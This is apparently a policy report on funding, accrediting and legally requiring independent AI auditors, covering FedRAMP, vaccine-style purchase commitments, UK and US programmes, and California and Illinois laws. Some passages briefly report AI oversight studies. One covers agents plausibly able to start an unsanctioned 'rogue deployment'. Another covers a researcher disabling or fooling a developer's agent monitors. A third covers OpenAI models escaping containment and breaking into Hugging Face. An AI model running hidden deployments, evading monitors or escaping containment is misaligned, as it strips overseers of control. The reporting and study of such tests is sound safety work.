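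Authorisation is expensive. For *Cloud Security* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, sent questions to 13 providers and six agencies. Eight providers estimated that authorisation had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million. The assessor's fee may be a small part of the higher totals. One provider's figure of about $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small company's $3 million also covered staff, contractors and changes to its systems. Agencies estimated their own costs at between $12,000 and $706,000 for each service they sponsored.

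It was also slow. By mid-2024 the programme had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years and had more than 75 waiting for its review, according to FedRAMP (2025). Authorisation took over a year on average in 2024 and about five weeks after reforms in 2025, according to an official estimate in Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). FedRAMP ended the 2025 fiscal year with 144 new authorisations and no backlog. Since the reforms mainly changed the government's own review, that review probably caused the worst delays, not a shortage of assessors.

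The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme has the opposite problem. It requires defence contractors to pass security audits by one of 103 authorised organisations. Experts told ExecutiveGov that the Pentagon needed more auditors to reduce long waits and high costs before a key deadline. Small and medium-sized contractors were especially at risk of missing the deadline and losing business.

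New assessors cannot fill such a gap quickly. FedRAMP tells firms to expect at least a year in an accreditation programme before it will consider recognising them, and it accepts no work from unrecognised assessors. FedRAMP (2026) permanently bars any assessor whose recognition it has revoked twice. These rules protect quality but slow entry. Existing assessors have also told FedRAMP that the cost of training junior staff was limiting their growth. The experienced firms are extending their lead, and by April 2026 Schellman (2026) alone had assessed 200 services.

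A FedRAMP authorisation has not always meant confidence in a product's security. In early 2020 the Justice Department adopted GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data, and the service then went to FedRAMP for final review. ProPublica found that reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data and never got the detail they wanted. A former reviewer said that two assessment firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams.

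FedRAMP broke off the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work. A new team restarted it in 2024 and also concluded that it lacked confidence in the system's security. FedRAMP authorised the service that December anyway, largely because so many agencies already used it, but warned them about unknown risks.

Agencies could deploy GCC High while the review was under way, and each new user made a refusal more disruptive. An AI purchasing rule could avoid this by limiting a system to a small trial until its audit is complete. Someone would also have to enforce the rule. Nine agencies reported using cloud services in late 2022 that FedRAMP had not authorised, and GAO blamed this partly on weak monitoring by the budget office.

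### A promise to buy audits that nobody yet sells

FedRAMP's early assessors could count on a steady flow of customers. When evaluators lack that assurance, an advance market commitment is useful because it guarantees enough sales to cover their setup costs.

The best-known example concerned vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers had little reason to build capacity for poor countries that could pay only a few dollars a dose. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment. Manufacturers that joined agreed to supply an approved vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the donors added another $3.50 to an early share of the doses. GSK and Pfizer signed the first agreements in 2010. The donors paid the subsidy only on doses delivered, so a manufacturer whose vaccine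 failed would have received none of it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator needs $4 million to hire staff, build secure facilities and obtain accreditation. It expects to earn $2.5 million from private customers over its first three years, after the cost of serving them. It is $1.5 million short, so it does not open. A health ministry then offers to buy a fixed number of audits at $400,000 each. Each audit costs the evaluator $250,000, which leaves $150,000 towards the set-up cost.

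| Audits the ministry promises to buy | Ministry's total payment | Left for set-up costs | With private revenue added | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $2.4 million | $0.9 million | $3.4 million | Stays out, because it would lose $0.6 million |
| 10 | $4 million | $1.5 million | $4 million | Breaks even, so it could go either way |
| 12 | $4.8 million | $1.8 million | $4.3 million | Opens, with $0.3 million to spare |
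| 20 | $8 million | $3 million | $5.5 million | Opens, with $1.5 million to spare |

If the ministry promises to buy six audits, no evaluator comes forward, and the ministry loses time but no money. A promise of 12 is enough to attract an evaluator. If the ministry promises 20, it commits $3.2 million more than it needed to, which is wasteful unless it has a use for the other eight audits.

The right number of guaranteed audits depends on private demand, which is hard to forecast for a service that barely exists. If the evaluator expected only $1 million from private customers, it would need 20 guaranteed audits to break even. If it expected $4.5 million, it would open without any guarantee, and the ministry could buy audits at the market price. If that price turned out to be $300,000, a promise to pay $400,000 each for 12 audits would waste $1.2 million. The ministry could waste the whole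 $4.8 million if its standard were loose enough for a superficial audit to qualify.

That last danger was smaller with vaccines. Clinical trials can show whether a vaccine works, but there is no agreed standard yet for a rigorous AI audit. A vaccine manufacturer also doesn't need another company's permission to make a dose, whereas an evaluator could spend its $4 million and then find that no frontier developer will give it access. The ministry would have to secure that access first, for instance by making it a condition of its own AI contracts.

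GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already well advanced when the donors made their promise, so the money did more to expand supply than to develop new vaccines. By the same logic, a commitment suits AAL-2 audits, which mainly need more trained people and better access. AAL-3 audits depend on tools that are still immature, so grants to develop those tools would be a better first step.

### Weak agencies, dominant buyers and changes of government

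Agencies may be no better than private buyers at recognising a bad audit. Officials from five of the six agencies that GAO questioned said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a cloud service, and AI audits would demand rarer skills. A central body could do the difficult work for all of them. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already test frontier models, so their staff could draft tender conditions and check a sample of the audit reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest a demanding check, in which a second auditor with equivalent access repeats the first one's work.

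But a central body can also be too weak. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff and contractors described it as little more than a rubber stamp, which makes its shorter review times less impressive. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, defends its reforms. It says the programme's job is to give agencies enough information to judge a service's security themselves, but this returns the decision to the agencies that lacked the staff to make it.

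A government large enough to create a market can also distort it. Evaluators will learn to produce whatever report the tender specifies, and may stop looking for dangers it leaves out. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that overconfident official expectations could discourage evaluators from experimenting. Public requirements can also favour large suppliers. Eight cloud providers, three of them small businesses, told GAO that adapting their services to FedRAMP's rules was costly and slow, often because they had built those services for commercial customers. An agency can reduce the distortion by dividing its contracts among several evaluators and letting auditors choose part of each audit's scope. It can also reduce small suppliers' costs by letting one audit count for every public contract.

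Evaluators that depend on public money are exposed to politics. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the agency could not meet providers for six weeks during the US government shutdown of October and November 2025, which delayed a pilot already strained by unexpected demand. Earlier that year the Trump administration had cut the programme's staff and budget. An evaluator that hires people to work on a ministry's contracts has to consider that the next minister may cancel those contracts, so it will charge more or decline the work.

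Thurnherr and colleagues see the same uncertainty as a reason to act early. Public institutes may lose their funding, and evaluators with several sources of income could carry on without them. A binding multi-year commitment also gives evaluators more security than an annual budget does. The vaccine donors had the World Bank back their pledges, so manufacturers did not have to worry that one government would withdraw.

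Even a dependable public buyer can influence only companies that want its business. Brundage and colleagues point out that not all frontier developers sell to government agencies, and that some, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritize selling to outsiders. Reaching those companies would take a law that applies whether or not they sell anything.

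## The case for building up evaluators first

The strongest argument for investing in evaluators first is that a good evaluator takes years to build, while a government or a large customer can announce a requirement overnight. A law can require every frontier developer to hire an auditor, but it can't ensure that enough competent auditors exist when it takes effect. Contract clauses and purchasing rules have the same limit. If evaluators are not ready, the result will be long queues or bad audits.

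Demand for evaluators can rise suddenly, as it did in the second half of 2026. In October, CNBC (2026) reported that independent evaluators had occupied a "relatively sleepy corner" of the AI industry two months earlier. By October, six large companies had signed the White House accord on outside auditors, and METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had fewer than 50 full-time staff. As an invented example, suppose each company needs two AAL-2 audits a year and each audit occupies eight people for four months. If METR did all 12 audits, they would occupy 32 of its staff all year, leaving few people for its own research.

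Buyers waiting in a queue at least know they have no audit, while those who get a superficial one may believe it is good. Brundage wants demand to grow fast enough to support more evaluators, but not so fast that they produce masses of poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines. Poor tools are already on sale. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report that suggests as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

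*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses German boiler inspection as a model. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery and killed one person. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie want AI to have inspectors before its first disaster. The example supports early investment, but it is weaker evidence that supply can come before demand, because businesses with an interest in safe boilers founded the association themselves.

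### What an evaluator needs

Money buys some of an evaluator's needs within months and others only slowly.

| Need | What money buys quickly | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Better salaries, contractors | People who know how developers train models and have no stake in the result |
| Domain experts | Short contracts with doctors, lawyers or biologists | Turning their knowledge into a reliable test |
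| Secure facilities | Separate computers, locked rooms, security consultants | Developers' confidence that their secrets are safe |
| Computing power | Cloud computing and use of public models | Access to unreleased models |
| Tested methods | More researchers and more test runs | Evidence that test results predict behaviour in real use |
| Legal capacity | Lawyers | Protection from lawsuits over honest findings |
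| Reputation | Very little | A record of accurate reports |

METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that the central constraint on its work is hiring excellent researchers and engineers. Developers' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of training, so METR needs people those developers also want to hire. Barnes said that fundraising limits recruitment "to some degree", especially as AI companies raise their pay.

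Higher salaries don't solve every hiring problem, because many experts hold shares in AI companies, and shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

An evaluator can borrow some of the expertise it lacks. Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity testing firm, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university. This is probably the fastest way to assemble a team for a single audit. It also risks leaving nobody feeling responsible for the whole audit, so Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for its scope, conclusions and report.

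Evaluators need to be secure before they get deep access. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models. METR's *Updates* describes a later incident in which attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. Better equipment and outside consultants help, but a developer will still want to know how the evaluator has handled confidential material in the past.

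Computing power is much easier to buy than better methods. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing that the research group received in July 2026. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that each step from a single model to a full system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation. A grant can pay researchers to work on this problem, but it cannot guarantee that they will solve it by a contract's deadline.

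Evaluators also face legal risks out of proportion to their fees. A developer whose share price falls after a critical report could sue an evaluator that has a tiny fraction of its money. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects evaluators who act in good faith and follow established practice. The rule would have to be narrow enough that evaluator and developer could not both escape liability for the same harm. Developers could promise some of this protection by contract without waiting for a law.

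Reputation takes the longest to build. METR's first full year of operation was 2023. In early 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access it calls unprecedented. A new evaluator with the same budget would be unlikely to get that access in its first year.

### How much money has arrived

METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC. The two figures are not directly comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced an award of about $17 million, more than METR received from all its donors that year. Even so, METR's funding has clearly grown a lot.

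AVERI launched in January 2026 with $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which was to cover 14 staff for two years. At that planned rate of spending, the initial $7.5 million would last about 14 months. The full budget comes to about $460,000 per person per year, including all other costs. At the same rate per person, METR's $71 million would support 50 people for about three years, or less if its large-scale testing raises the cost per researcher.

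Venture capital is also coming into the field. Vals AI, a company that tests how well models do professional work, announced a $40 million round in August 2026. Gray Swan, an AI security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, raised $40 million too, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that he expected an "influx of capital" into the field.

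### What each kind of money leads evaluators to do

Grants let an evaluator investigate questions that no customer would pay to have answered. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR used its access to the four companies' internal models to study whether AI agents working inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation.

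A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A carmaker would have little reason to commission such a test.

Grants also pay for tools that other evaluators can use. METR has released Hawk, software for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and its users include at least one government unit. Sean McGregor of AVERI created BenchRisk, which assesses the quality of AI benchmarks. An auditor could apply it to a developer's private tests and report on their quality without revealing their contents. Shared tools make it cheaper to start an evaluator, though a new one still needs people who can interpret the results.

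A grant-funded evaluator has to keep its donors interested, and donors may care more about catastrophic risks than about whether a clinical advice system gives correct doses. The evaluator also gets little practice serving customers. METR limits its dependence on any one donor by taking funding from many foundations and individuals, as well as the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

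Venture investors push an evaluator towards large markets. Vals works with lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors to build tests of how well models do those jobs. Its chief executive, Krishnan (2026), reported in *Series A* that its revenue in 2026 had already reached eight times the 2025 total. This counts against Liao's view that evaluation start-ups struggle to find customers outside safety. But these customers mostly want to know which model does the job best.

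The sums involved explain this emphasis. Investors valued Vals at $400 million. If six frontier developers each bought two AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each, they would spend $12 million in total, and several evaluators would compete for it. Selling to the thousands of businesses that choose between AI models offers more room for growth. Vals does some safety work, including new tests of AI's cyberattack abilities, but a company in its position has good reason to keep safety a small part of the business.

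Vals's lead investor, the venture firm a16z, sees it as an independent scorekeeper. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Moody's and S&P, two of the credit-rating agencies that Zeltser used as a warning about AIUC-1. Gray Swan plans to spend part of its new funding on closer relationships with frontier developers. Eleven recent system cards name Gray Swan as a security evaluator, so its commercial growth depends partly on the goodwill of companies whose models it tests.

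Government funds favour new methods and national priorities. Britain's AI Assurance Innovation Fund is meant to support research, prototypes and pilot projects in the eight sectors of the country's industrial strategy, according to OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). An earlier British competition gave four teams more than £500,000 in total to develop ways of auditing AI for bias, and their solutions are now public. Funding of this kind encourages evaluators to invent tools but does less to help them employ staff who can use those tools on one system after another.

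### Britain's attempt to build a profession

The British government has tried to improve the whole supply of assurance. In its September 2025 roadmap, it identified four barriers: unclear quality, scarce skills, poor access to information and too little innovation. It promised action on each, but a year later most of the work was unfinished.

| Promise in September 2025 | Responsible body | Position in September 2026 |
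|---|---|---|
| A consortium to prepare for an AI assurance profession | BCS, with the technology department (DSIT) | Launched in June 2026 for an initial year |
| A voluntary code of ethics | The consortium | In progress |
| A framework of skills and competencies | The consortium | In progress |
| A map of the information that evaluators need | The consortium | In progress |
| An £11 million innovation fund, with a first round in spring 2026 | DSIT | Measurement centre launched, applications to the fund only now opening |

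BCS, the professional body for people who work in IT, leads the consortium. The consortium's other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. The trade association techUK runs an industry advisory group, through which companies that build and buy AI can comment on the drafts. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium is also due to recommend a route to a formally recognised profession, whose members will probably use a professional register to show that they follow the code.

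The consortium began work nine months after the roadmap appeared. In September 2026, techUK's *One year on* (2026) still described a sector with no agreed competency framework, unclear career paths and no professional body to uphold standards. DSIT plans to wait for the framework before deciding whether to invest more in training. If the consortium uses its full year, that decision will come in mid-2027 at the earliest, and any new courses will take longer.

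Employers have to train people themselves in the meantime. The Alan Turing Institute, which studied auditors' skills with DSIT, found that firms rely on in-house training because relevant courses are expensive and offer little practical help. It also found that technical assessors need deep knowledge of complex AI systems, while people who audit a company's governance need more skill in leadership and strategy. Both need to understand the sector a system operates in. One contributor to ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* said that no university course exists and that people teach themselves.

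Most of the public money appears to have gone into measurement. DSIT awarded NPL, Britain's national measurement institute, a four-year contract from April 2026 to run a Centre for AI Measurement. Greenberg's *UK Launches New Centre for AI Measurement* puts the centre's government funding at £10.5 million, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If all its money comes from that fund, only about £500,000 remains for everyone else, unless the centre passes some on. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* mentions future funding opportunities.

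The centre's work could still help every evaluator. Its tasks include developing new testing tools, researching ways to measure highly capable systems and helping companies check their own assurance products. If two evaluators measure driver distraction differently, the carmaker cannot compare their results, and a common measure would fix that. But the centre's budget of £10.5 million over four years, or about £2.6 million a year, is small for a sector that the government valued at £1.01 billion in 2024.

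Accreditation was already under way when the roadmap appeared. By September 2025, seven certification bodies, including LRQA, Schellman and the British Standards Institution, were close to completing the UKAS pilot for certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Another 12 were still applying. UKAS was observing assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India, and had to bring in outside specialists for technical expertise.

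The pilot applied ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Neither standard covers product testing or audits of frontier developers.

### People, methods or firms

Suppose the carmaker wants someone to test its assistant for driver distraction. It could check a professional register to see whether the tester has the right skills. It could look for a certified process, one whose method of measuring distraction meets a published standard. Or it could choose an accredited firm, whose competence and impartiality an outside body has assessed. The UK government compared these three ways of signalling quality and decided to start with the first, which focuses on the skills of individual professionals.

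People can gain professional status through certification, by learning a subject and proving their knowledge of it. They can also gain it through registration, where an authority checks their existing skills and experience against professional standards, as in dentistry. The government thought either could help firms attract customers and give newcomers a recognisable career. It pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which has defined general standards and specialisms for its field. However, it considered a regulated profession premature, and suggested starting with auditing because it is relatively mature.

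Certified processes ranked lower because methods are still changing. A certificate might suggest that experts agree on a method when they do not, and having to renew it could discourage an evaluator from improving the method. Evaluators also combine processes differently for each client, so a certificate for one process might cover only part of the job. The government cited experience with the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took an average of six months to a year and cost more than many firms could afford.

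Accrediting firms was also difficult, because AI assurance covers such varied services that a single test of competence would be hard to write, and because accreditors had few standards to apply. The government thought accredited certification of a firm's management system might be the most practical option for now. That would show that the firm works consistently, but not that its tests are rigorous.

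Starting with people makes sense while methods are unsettled, because a tester who understands statistics and machine learning can learn new methods. But a register can't show whether employers give testers enough time or whether developers give them enough access. BCS has an institutional interest in registration. It has recommended making registration a condition of all public-sector technology roles, according to Engineering Council's *Industry news*, and now leads the group designing the likely register.

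Accountants may be able to start sooner with rules they already have. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, said in its *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that auditors can apply ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, to AI, though she acknowledged a debate over whether it is sufficient. General audit rules can require an auditor to document evidence and declare conflicts of interest, but they don't cover how to find out whether a model is deceiving its users.

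### Who would check the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose combining credentials for people with accreditation for firms. Every accredited auditor would first show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, information security or the evaluation of model capabilities. For example, a biosecurity specialist could judge whether a model gives dangerous help with viruses without claiming to know whether thieves could steal its weights. A firm's accreditation would depend on its staff's credentials and its quality controls.

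People without accreditation could do limited technical work on an audit, gaining experience while a qualified auditor took responsibility. Brundage and colleagues see academic researchers as especially promising recruits. Many already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. A training course could prepare a machine-learning researcher for audit work much faster than a new degree programme could. Some of those researchers will later want jobs at AI companies, however, so the scheme would need rules on conflicts of interest.

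Even an auditor with good credentials can do a bad audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It would set standards, inspect audits, and fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It would be a private non-profit so that it could pay more than the civil service, but a government would have final approval of its standards. Several governments might appoint members of its board, which would also need strong representation from outside the AI and auditing industries.

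The new body would recruit from the same small group of experts as the evaluators, so each inspector it hired in its early years could leave the evaluators with one fewer auditor. It would also need a law to give it real authority. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers begin by funding independent studies of how many audits evaluators can perform and how well. California has already passed a law to create a state registry of AI auditors.

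Evaluators have started to develop common standards themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that includes AVERI, has published AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed successor that would cover practical questions, such as when an auditor should see information about a model's training and whether the auditor should work on the developer's laptops to keep that information secure.

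### If paying customers never come

The main objection to subsidising evaluators is that they may never find paying customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". If donors lose interest before evaluators find customers, the evaluators will close, their staff will probably take jobs at AI companies, and much of the money will have bought only a few years of reports.

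This objection is weaker now that some customers have come. Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture directly for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company for a period. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports growing demand from buyers in defence, finance and health. Both examples also show a risk of waiting, because a company that needs evaluators in a hurry will choose among those that already exist, and large consulting firms can supply staff more quickly than a small specialist.

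Some subsidies would also keep their value even if demand for verification turned out to be weak. Anyone can use a public testing tool after the organisation that built it has closed. A researcher who learned to audit models could work for a government institute or join a developer's safety team. Money spent on rent and routine reports has much less lasting value, so funders who doubt future demand should favour tools, training and research into methods.

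Free audits can also discourage paying customers. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for its work on a report about how OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. That helped protect its independence, but a commercial evaluator charging $1 million for an audit would struggle to compete with a respected one that charges nothing. Donors could reduce this problem by funding free audits only where the public gets most of the benefit, such as audits of models that a developer uses only internally. Product testers, whose customers gain directly from the results, could then charge the full cost of their work.

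## The case for legal audit requirements and licensed verifiers

Private buyers, public agencies and donors can all stop paying for audits. An insurer can exclude AI losses, a new minister can cancel a contract, and a foundation can move on to another cause. The White House accord on outside auditors is also voluntary. A law requiring every frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year would give evaluators customers for as long as it stayed in force, so they could train staff and build secure facilities with less fear of losing the work.

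A law can also make developers pay for checks that no customer wants enough to buy. In the earlier hypothetical example, customers would cover only a fifth of the cost of an audit that looked for ways criminals could use a model. A legal requirement would make the developer pay the rest. Its rivals would have to pay for audits too, so spending money on safety would no longer put a careful developer at a competitive disadvantage.

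Legal audit requirements would also give evaluators more bargaining power. Today, if a developer refuses to show an evaluator its training logs, the evaluator can accept less access or decline the work, and declining does the developer little harm. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If developers legally needed an audit report to operate, an evaluator who refused to sign would be withholding something the developer needed.

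That leverage disappears if the developer can hire a more obliging auditor. Suppose five firms sell audits, and four of them insist on seeing the logs. The developer hires the fifth, and the others learn that insisting loses them business. A licence can prevent this if it requires all five to examine the logs and a public body revokes it from any firm that doesn't. The full case for legislation therefore includes both requiring developers to buy audits and licensing the firms that sell them. Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, and California has begun to regulate auditors.

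### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, sets out an influential design for such a system. Governments would require every AI company to buy regulatory services from a private regulator. The government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators, which would compete for clients and devise their own methods of achieving that outcome. It would monitor the results and could withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

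For driver assistants, the target might be a limit on distraction-related crashes per million kilometres. One private regulator might require simulator tests before launch, while another might monitor drivers' eyes in cars already on the road. If monitoring prevented as many crashes at half the cost, the second regulator would win more clients, and officials wouldn't need to know in advance which method was better.

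Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and government regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation does not make companies answer to the public. In their design, elected governments set the goal and private experts choose the methods. Clark's company would be among the businesses regulated in such a market.

The design depends on the government being able to tell whether a regulator has met its target. It can do this for crashes by counting them, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the government wants the annual chance that a frontier model contributes to a mass-casualty attack to stay below 1 in 10,000, and a lax regulator lets it rise to 1 in 100. The chance of ten years passing without an attack is still 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the government would probably see no attacks even though the regulator had missed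 its target by a factor of 100. For dangers like these, the government would have to inspect the regulator's methods directly, which takes much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. A private regulator with only three clients, unlike one with a thousand, could go out of business if a client left because it disliked the regulator's rules.

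### Fathom's voluntary version

Fathom wants a government to authorise a marketplace of independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, IVOs would assess outcomes such as child safety, data privacy and whether people can control an AI system. The idea is close to regulatory markets, and Hadfield gave the keynote at a February 2026 workshop on IVOs in Paris, described in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*.

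The main difference is that Hadfield and Clark would require companies to take part, while Fathom would offer them a legal advantage called a rebuttable presumption. If someone sued a company that had passed an IVO's check, the court would assume that the company had met a heightened standard of care unless the other side proved otherwise. Suppose a distracted driver hits a pedestrian, who then sues the supplier of the car's assistant. The pedestrian would normally have to show that the supplier was careless. If the supplier had passed the check, the pedestrian would also have to overcome the presumption, perhaps by showing that the supplier had hidden test results from the IVO.

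How many companies would volunteer for audits depends partly on how much they expect to lose in court. If, hypothetically, an audit cost $1 million and companies expected the presumption to cut their claims payments by a tenth, a developer expecting to pay $50 million a year in claims would save $5 million. A company expecting to pay $5 million would save only $500,000, so it would not volunteer unless the audit brought other benefits.

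A presumption also shifts some of the cost of accidents from companies to the people they injure. That may be reasonable if the IVO's checks make accidents rarer, but if the checks are lenient, victims lose some legal protection and get nothing in return.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* lists Fathom as the source of California's IVO bill. The bill became law, but the final version is considerably weaker than Fathom's model.

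### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires companies to be audited, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no one has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in the state. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both bills. Their endorsement committed them to little, since the laws mainly bind auditors.

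From 1 January 2029, California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an auditor who checks whether they do would probably have to register, while a researcher who tests a model for dangerous abilities without judging the company's legal compliance probably would not.

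Auditors who register have to list their accreditations, the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency publishes these details with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The law doesn't require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registering it. It does set rules on independence:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee from the client does not count as one by itself.
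- It may not audit anything it materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- It may not assign a person who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while working on its audit.

An earlier draft of the law would have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them join the client the day after they finish, which gives auditors who want such a job a reason to be lenient.

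The auditor's report must list deficiencies, possible remedies and any material gaps in the access it received. The list of gaps could show a reader how much the auditor could not check, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client. The auditor must keep its records for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

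Licensed accountants have to register, but the law deems them to meet its rules on independence and the contents of reports if they follow their profession's standards and cover the required subjects. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. These provisions give accounting firms a head start because they already have the necessary procedures, while a specialist evaluator may have to write its own. On the same conditions, the law also deems accountants to meet its requirement that an audit team have the specialised expertise for the job, although general audit standards don't cover how to detect deception by an AI model.

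SB 813 lets auditors apply for official designation as an IVO but does not require it. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, risk assessment methods, conflicts of interest and freedom from the audited company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses the going rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must cover failings such as misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses. After its first year, an IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes to its funding.

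The law does not reserve any work for IVOs, so for now the status is mainly a mark of quality. A July 2026 California State Assembly analysis describes a more ambitious version of the bill, with audits against an "advanced safety standard" and a state commission on AI standards, but the enacted law includes neither.

**An audit may count in court.** In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much weaker than Fathom's presumption. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the phrase is unclear but may let courts treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the company. If the pedestrian's lawyer obtained a report listing a fault the supplier had never repaired, the report would be powerful evidence against the supplier. Where audits are voluntary,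 some companies may decide it is safer not to have one.

Newsom then moved up the agency's deadlines. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, eight months ahead of the statutory deadline, and until 1 December 2027 to open the auditor registry, 13 months early. The Mondaq guide gives both May and December for the registry, but the order applies the May deadline only to IVOs. The order does not change the date when unregistered audits become illegal, so the registry should be open for about a year before auditors have to use it.

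### Illinois requires the audits

Illinois started by creating buyers for audits. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

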